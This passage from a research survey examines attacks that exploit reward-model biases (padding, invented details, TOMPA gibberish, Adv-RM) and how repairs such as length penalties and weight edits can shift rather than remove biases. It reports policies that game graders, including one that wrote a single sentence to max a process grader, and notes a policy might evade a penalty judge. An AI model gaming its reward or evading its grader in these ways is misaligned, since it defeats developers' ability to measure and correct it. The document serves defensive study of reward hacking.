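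The three targeted reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork-Gemma 27B gave high rewards to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, so an attacker would need to train a new policy for each. One training run took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

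### Is slight rewording too weak?

Bukharin and colleagues object that earlier attacks barely change an answer's meaning, so the target reward model and the gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement in their simulated tests, rarely disagree about the altered answer. They tested a rewriting attack called StyleAdv, in which a Llama model rewrote answers in five styles, including Shakespearean English and Biblical prose. It never succeeded, even with 50 attempts per prompt.

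That is good evidence against those particular edits. But there is little reason to expect a reward model to favour Biblical prose, and neither StyleAdv nor TextFooler tried padding, invented details or the other edits that have raised rewards elsewhere. The simulated test also can't detect a bias that the target shares with the gold reward model. The target probably learned to share the gold model's preferences, because the gold model had labelled its training data.

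Adv-RM has the same weakness. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a bad answer if both reward models score it highly. A tester who rewrites answers and asks people to compare them can find a bias that every available reward model shares.

A rewriting attack also needs a description of the edit before it starts. Wang and colleagues could test triple spaces on 20 topics because they had already named the attribute. Pathmanathan and Huang concede that REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them. Adv-RM's answers are readable enough for a person to guess why they score highly, and a rewriter can then test the guess. For example, it could strip the punctuation from ordinary answers to see whether Nemotron 340B's reward rises. If the reward doesn't rise, something else must also contribute to the attacking answers' high rewards.

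### How high can the reward go?

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the text be language. Their attack, TOMPA, needs only the target reward model's scores. A language model writes an answer, and a fixed mapping replaces each token with another, which turns the answer into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers whose gibberish versions score higher.

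TOMPA's main target was Skywork-Llama-8B. On 100 prompts, GPT-5's answers had a mean reward of 17.48. TOMPA's gibberish averaged 33.64 with one code and 43.78 with another, and at least 97.6% of the texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger gap in mean reward implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a labeller would choose the gibberish.

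Gibberish doesn't normally score well. Random tokens averaged −3.42, and the coded answers behind the 43.78 reward averaged −18.15 before training. The high rewards are also hard to trace to any one feature. With the weaker code, the first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, and the reward jumped above 30 when the last 256 tokens were included. A tester couldn't turn that jump into an attribute to try on other answers.

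### The attacks compared

The table puts the five kinds of attack side by side. An empty cell means that no comparable figure exists.

| Attack | Access | Scores used | Readable result? | Worse text outscores a better answer | Gain on Skywork-Llama-8B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewriting | None to make the edit | 1 to measure each rewrite | Yes | 16–32% | 2.5 (invented details) |
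| Searched rewriting | Target's scores | 25 per question for BITE | Yes | | 0.4 (triple spaces) |
| REFORM | Target's scores, writer's token probabilities | 5 per token | Mostly | | |
| Adv-RM | Scores from the target and a second reward model | | Partly | 79–100% | |
| TOMPA | Target's scores | 512 per training step | No | 93–100% | 16–26 |

The success rates were measured too differently to rank the attacks precisely. The range for fixed rewriting comes from *HARVE*, which counts ties as successes and includes some bad answers that weren't made by editing good ones. People judged Adv-RM's answers, while TOMPA's rate is based on the assumption that gibberish is worse than GPT-5's answer. The reward gains also use different baselines, since the gain from rewriting is measured against the original answer and TOMPA's is measured against GPT-5's. The targets differ too, as *Turning Bias into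 Bugs* tested BITE on LLM judges.

Even so, TOMPA's smaller gain is more than six times the gain from invented details on the same reward model. Searched rewriting also needs new scores for every question, whereas an attacker who has trained a policy can use it on new prompts without further scoring.

A leaderboard competitor would probably still choose rewriting, because padded or overconfident answers look ordinary, while anyone who read TOMPA's entries would notice the gibberish.

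### Graders that pass the rewording test

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares rewording with training as ways to attack process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. A Skywork grader estimates the chance of success at each step, and the solution gets the last step's grade. A Qwen grader looks for the first mistake, and the solution gets the lowest grade of any step. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

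GPT-4o edited mathematics solutions and questions, and the researchers measured the average change in grade.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both graders look robust on the usual rewriting test, but they are less reliable on corrupted reasoning. Skywork's grade barely fell when GPT-4o added a false assumption. Qwen's average grade fell a long way, but many of the corrupted solutions kept their high grades. Some of these grades may be fair. In the printed example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, but the later steps never use this assumption, so a grader could reasonably ignore it.

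The researchers then trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, using only the grades as its reward. When the Qwen grader supplied the grades, they reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and stop. A solution's grade is set by its lowest-scoring step, so writing more steps could lower the grade but not raise it.

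Against a smaller Skywork grader with 1.5 billion parameters, the grade rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The conference summary of *Reward Under Attack* combines the two runs when it reports near-perfect scores with under 4% of answers correct. The experiment shows that grades could rise almost to the maximum without any real progress. It doesn't show that training on the grades ruined a capable model, because the policy, which also had 1.5 billion parameters, solved almost none of these problems to begin with.

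The Qwen result is the clearer warning about rewriting tests, because the researchers used the same grader to test the edits and to train the policy. An attack that used this grader's gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the grade had also failed. On held-out problems, the tokens lowered the Qwen grader's average from 0.287 to 0.245, while they raised the small Skywork grader's from 0.305 to 0.924. Yet the policy learned to exploit the Qwen grader without strange tokens. A rewriting test that deleted everything after a solution's first sentence could have found the same weakness.

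Tiwari and colleagues also reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to new problems after training, and the average grade fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training. They attribute that 43% to style.

A fall of 0.169 is far larger than the 0.02 drop from rewording ordinary solutions, although the 0.02 figure comes from the 7B grader. A grader can therefore seem insensitive to wording until a policy has optimised its wording for that grader. Almost any change to closely optimised text may lower its score, so the fall needn't mean that the grader gives higher scores to a particular describable style. Rewording the untrained model's solutions as well would show how much of the fall comes from GPT-4o's editing.

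### Will a policy learn the edits that a rewriter finds?

As with triple spaces, a policy may never learn an edit that its starting model almost never makes. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta$ to the reward of any answer, and the starting model makes it with probability $p_0$. Under the ideal solution for training with penalty $\beta$, the policy makes the edit in half of its answers when

$$\Delta=\beta\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

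With $\beta=0.1$, the gain needed depends on how common the edit is at the start:

| Starting frequency | Gain needed (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 answer in 5 | 0.14 |
| 1 answer in 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 1 answer in 1,000,000 | 1.38 |

Triple spaces gain 0.41 points on Skywork-Llama-8B, so the starting model would need to use them in about one answer in 60. Invented details gain 2.52 points, which is enough in every row. A real policy is also limited to learning from the answers it samples. A run that samples 512 answers per step sees about 51,000 in 100 steps, so an edit that occurs once in a million answers has only about a 5% chance of appearing at all.

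TOMPA's gibberish is harder to reach. Its gain of 26 points would be enough to reach it if the starting model wrote such text with probability about $10^{-114}$. But if an ordinary model gave each of 2,048 tokens a 1% chance, the whole text would have a probability of $10^{-4096}$. Repetition makes later tokens more likely and many different texts might score as well, so the true gap is smaller but probably still enormous. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker with no penalty and put the code between it and the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly argue that a policy that stays close to its starting model won't produce REFORM's misspelled answers if the starting model doesn't.

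After prolonged ordinary training in the Adv-RM experiments, the policy often wrote good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting, and people confirmed its attacks only 18–24% of the time. Readable edits may therefore be a better guide to ordinary training than Adv-RM or TOMPA attacks, even though those attacks get higher scores.

In another experiment, training increased some surface features more consistently than others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used three reward models to rank pairs of answers and then trained a Gemma 2 model on the rankings. After training, Gemma's answers were 16–26% longer and used 26–43% more bold type. Exclamation marks became more common with one of the reward models and less common with the other two. This training method often lengthens answers anyway, so the reward models may not account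 for all of the added length.

### What does a passed test rule out?

If a tester makes one kind of edit to 100 answers and none succeeds as an attack, the true success rate with the same instruction and rewriter is probably below 3% on similar prompts. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps the best of many rewrites, or to kinds of edits the tester didn't try. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B would probably resist simple padding on mathematics, judging by the length tests of Fein and colleagues, but it scored TOMPA's gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

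A failed test identifies an edit that a competitor could use immediately, whether or not a policy would learn it. To judge the risk from training, a developer also needs to sample the starting model and count how often it already makes the edit.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend stress-testing a grader before anyone relies on it by training a policy against it. If the reward rises but an independent measure of quality doesn't, the developer can read the policy's answers, describe what changed, and have a rewriter make the same change to ordinary answers. If the reward rises for the rewritten answers too, the developer has identified a specific bias and can test the next reward model for it without training another policy.

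## Do repairs to a reward model stop rewriting attacks?

After a tester finds a bias, developers can retrain the reward model on better data, edit its weights, or adjust the reward while a policy trains on it. Most of these repairs shrink the bias they target, but they may not leave an attacker with less to exploit, because removing one source of undeserved reward can make another more important.

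### Training on rewritten answers

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench's transformations, also proposed a repair. They had a language model paraphrase each training answer $y$ as $\tilde y$ and added a penalty to the usual loss when the two versions score differently:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}}+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

A score gap of 1 point adds a penalty of $\alpha$ and a gap of 2 points adds $4\alpha$, so the paraphrases that shift the score most have the most influence on training. An attacker would keep those same paraphrases.

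The penalty uses only paraphrases, but it helped with other transformations too. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, it roughly halved the drop in accuracy that transformations caused. When Wu and colleagues used the repaired reward model to improve a chatbot's answers, those answers won up to 59% of comparisons against answers improved with an ordinary reward model.

The penalty does not address edits that change the meaning, such as adding an invented trial. It can also do harm if a paraphrase makes an important detail vague, because the reward model then learns to ignore that detail.

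Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also trains the reward model on answers whose content has been changed. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. Other pairs are labeled as ties, so the loss is smallest when both answers get the same reward. Some of these ties place two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so a preference between them can only come from surface features, which nobody has to list in advance.

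Reward models trained with Crome were more accurate than ordinary ones under most of reWordBench's transformations, even though Crome doesn't train on them. But reWordBench mostly checks rankings, so these results don't measure how much a rewriter can still raise a single answer's score by editing it.

### Deleting a direction

Developers can remove a bias without retraining the reward model if the bias has a simple form inside it. The model's last layer represents a prompt and answer as a list of numbers, $h$, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those numbers, $w^\top h$. If padding shifts $h$ in much the same direction for every answer, developers can remove the component of $h$ along that direction.

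Fein and colleagues found the direction for length by averaging $h$ over padded solutions, subtracting the average over short ones, and scaling the result to length 1. Calling that direction $p$, the repair is

$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the repair removes everything along $p$. In an invented example with $h=(3,4)$, weights $(1,1)$ and $p=(1,0)$, the answer scores 7. Padding changes $h$ to $(5,4)$ and raises the score to 9. After the repair, the original and padded answers both score 4.

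The table shows the results of removing the length direction. The averages cover the same five reward models as the length tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and reward on RewardBench 2, DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| The same, Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Average size of the correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average size of the correlation within a problem, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.007 |
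| Best-of-64 accuracy, GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.3% |

Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation rises because it is one of the newer models that gave padded mathematics lower scores, so the repair raises its rewards for long answers. DeBERTa's 3.6-point improvement accounts for roughly all of the gain in best-of-64 accuracy, so the four newer models gained almost nothing on average. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues also built a new direction from its prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

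The paper describes the drop in RewardBench 2 score after the repair as insignificant, but its test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The measured loss of 0.8 points is better evidence that the repair lowers the score only slightly.

Removing the hedging direction worked well. Each reward model then tended to prefer the direct answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged answer on questions it had ranked incorrectly, so deleting "I'm not entirely sure" from a wrong answer would raise the reward less often. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

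For confidence labels such as "confidence: high", the effect of the repair depended on its strength. Full removal raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that helps one reward model is safe for another.

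The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. They conclude that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with signals the reward model needs.

This difference makes sense because padding and hedging are recognisable from an answer's wording, which a reward model can ignore while still using its information about the question. Agreement depends on both the user's message and the answer, and whether it deserves reward depends on whether the user is right. Subtracting a fixed direction lowers the reward for agreement even when the user is right. Fein and colleagues tried only linear repairs, so a nonlinear one might still separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement.

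### Editing the final weights

*HARVE* makes a related edit to the weights $w$ instead of to $h$. The two are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum, because

$$w^\top\big(h-\alpha(p^\top h)p\big)=\big(w-\alpha(p^\top w)p\big)^\top h.$$

HARVE removes several directions together, with the formula

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $w$ that lies along those directions. To find them, the researchers used RewardHackBench's legal pairs. For each reward model they chose the three or four kinds of flaw that fooled it most often. They then averaged the change in $h$ from the good answer to the flawed one, using only the pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher. Each kind of flaw had about 20 training pairs, so some directions came from just three examples.

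The selected values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. A value of 1 removes the part of $w$ along the chosen directions, and any higher value reverses its sign. At 2.50, that part becomes −1.5 times what it was, so features that used to raise the reward now lower it by a larger amount. This could create the opposite bias, as may have happened with length in the newer reward models.

According to the paper's results table, the edit raised how often the eight reward models scored the good answer higher on held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, from an average of 62% to 86%. The paper's text reports a smaller average gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same flawed answers mixed with ordinary preference data reached only about 70%.

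HARVE's effect on other flaws was small and mixed. According to the paper's text, performance improved for all eight reward models, but the table shows it falling for three of them, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Overall results on RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and style, hide larger declines. GRM-Llama 3B's accuracy doubled on chat, from 32% to 64%, but fell on mathematics, from 36% to 29%. The researchers also considered RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so its scores are not a fully independent check.

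One of their experiments suggests that the flaws aren't only a matter of general polish. They estimated a direction for style by comparing long and short good answers. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of each flaw's direction that remained after taking out style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

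The HARVE researchers showed that an edited reward model resists these planted flaws, but they didn't train a policy on one to test whether it would produce better answers.

### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues did train policies on a repaired reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a charge for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

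They used $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer is stated more confidently than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-question quiz | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | unchanged | unchanged |

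The penalty made the answers more confident and less accurate, and it made their stated confidence a worse guide to which ones were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair worked.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where repairing one bias shifts the pressure of training onto a related feature. For example, a length penalty could push a model to drop hedges. At the strongest setting, the penalty takes 0.8 points off for a ten-token hedge, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for admitting doubt.

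The experiment doesn't establish every step of that explanation. Shorter answers to quiz questions may also contain less of the reasoning that leads to the right answer, which would lower accuracy even if confidence had no effect. A run with the length penalty but no reward model would show how much of the damage comes from shortening alone. Either way, the penalised reward rose even though the answers got worse.

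### Why a fixed test can't certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a repair worked. Their proof uses three abstract features, which could stand for length, confidence and accuracy. Suppose only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair subtracts length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. The three features are uncorrelated in the fixed test set.

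Now train four different starting models on the repaired reward. In each model's own answers, length is correlated with the other features in a different way. The covariance rule that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy applies here too: when training stops rewarding length, features that accompany length fall, and features that accompany brevity rise. With every feature measured in standard deviations and the training penalty $\beta$ set to 1, the repair has these effects:

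| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another feature shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The fixed answers, their true quality, the reward model and the repair are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is also the same. The outcomes still differ. A larger test set or perfect knowledge of each answer's quality wouldn't help, because neither would show how the features vary together in the answers of the model being trained.

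(Confidence falls in two of these rows because longer answers are more confident there. If shorter answers are the more confident ones, a length repair raises confidence, as in the Llama runs.)

The theorem rules out a guarantee from fixed tests, but they can still be useful. The theorem also assumes that the test answers differ from the starting model's. If the answers come from that model, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them to estimate what training will do, although the estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from the starting model.

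A fixed test that measures only rankings also misses changes in reward scale. If a repair halves every reward, the rankings stay the same, but the same $\beta$ now penalizes the policy twice as much, relative to the reward, for moving away from its starting point. The repaired policy may then look better simply because training changed it less.

A second theorem shows that comparing policies trained before and after the repair is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in those policies' answers. The theorem also assumes that the developer can measure quality and has listed the features that might shift.

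### Signs of the same problem in published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a method that estimates how reward varies with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, which for three of them was stronger than the original. An attacker who edits an answer to one prompt would face these new biases, even though the average correlation across prompts is close to zero.

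Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs for reward models and related training methods. With five of them, answer quality fell in at least one reported setting, counting the team's own re-tests. Tests of another 12 found an improvement in a policy's answers, but too little was reported about other features to show that no bias had moved. The remaining 13 weren't tested for changes in the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 had the evidence needed to certify success, and none included a measure of confidence in a policy's answers. These repairs may still have worked, since the survey was based on what their papers reported.

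Repairing a reward model by penalizing length could encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had asked Reddit whether they had behaved badly and whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing with someone usually takes some explaining, so a length penalty may favor agreement.

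That correlation was measured in chatbots' replies, not in reward models' scores. When the researchers asked the same models for a separate yes-or-no verdict, the verdict's association with length was weak and not statistically reliable. The Llama policies trained with a length penalty also showed no significant change in sycophancy. The correlation makes substitution possible, but this experiment didn't find any.

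### What a rewriting test should do after a repair

None of these papers searches a repaired reward model for new attributes that raise its score, so what follows about rewriting attacks is an inference. After a repair, a tester needs to repeat the search over all attributes, including ones that were harmless before, because re-running only the edit that exposed the original bias can miss new ones. For example, after the strongest length penalty, a tester who padded answers would usually see the scores fall and might declare the reward model safe, even though deleting a ten-token hedge would gain 0.8 points more than it did before the penalty.

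The search should also use answers from a policy trained on the repaired reward. Wang and colleagues' search proposes attributes by comparing sampled answers, so samples from the old policy may not reveal a new pattern introduced by training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair with two or more unrelated starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even these tests can rule out substitution only among the features the tester measures.

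### Finding new exploits during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, build that repeated search into training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their rewards. It looks for undesirable behaviour in the answers that scored above average for their prompt, and describes it as a penalty. Each round adds at most one penalty, and a second check discards any that repeats an existing one. A smaller LLM judge then checks every new answer against the active list:

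$$r_t(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=0.5$, an answer that scores 3 and triggers two penalties gets a final score of 2. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and story writing. The reward model for counselling was trained on psychologists' preferences. LLM judges graded the answers on a separate benchmark for each task, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

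| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward while the benchmark scores fell. With the penalties, the reward ended lower and the benchmark scores ended higher. The benchmark scores still fell from their best values, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it.

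Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties also covered subtler habits, such as asking several questions at once or telling patients what they had realised before the patients said so themselves.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred answer triggered no penalty and the rejected answer triggered at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training pairs. After retraining, the model's accuracy on a fixed test set rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on it, the reward rose and the benchmark score eventually fell, as before. The search found mostly different exploits this time.

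This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model retrained on known exploits can remain vulnerable to others, and that its accuracy on fixed answers does not reveal this vulnerability. However, the evidence comes from one task, and a language model chose which behaviours to report, so the two lists may differ partly by chance.

The main results also depend on LLM judges. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmarks, but two other judges agreed that the penalties helped in counselling. No humans graded the final answers. The method can only penalise a behaviour after it has appeared, and checking every answer adds to the cost of training. A policy might also learn to evade the judge that enforces the penalties.

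The search doesn't establish that the reward model favours each behaviour on the list, because a behaviour can appear in high-scoring answers for other reasons. Without a rewriting test of each one, some penalties might discourage harmless behaviour.
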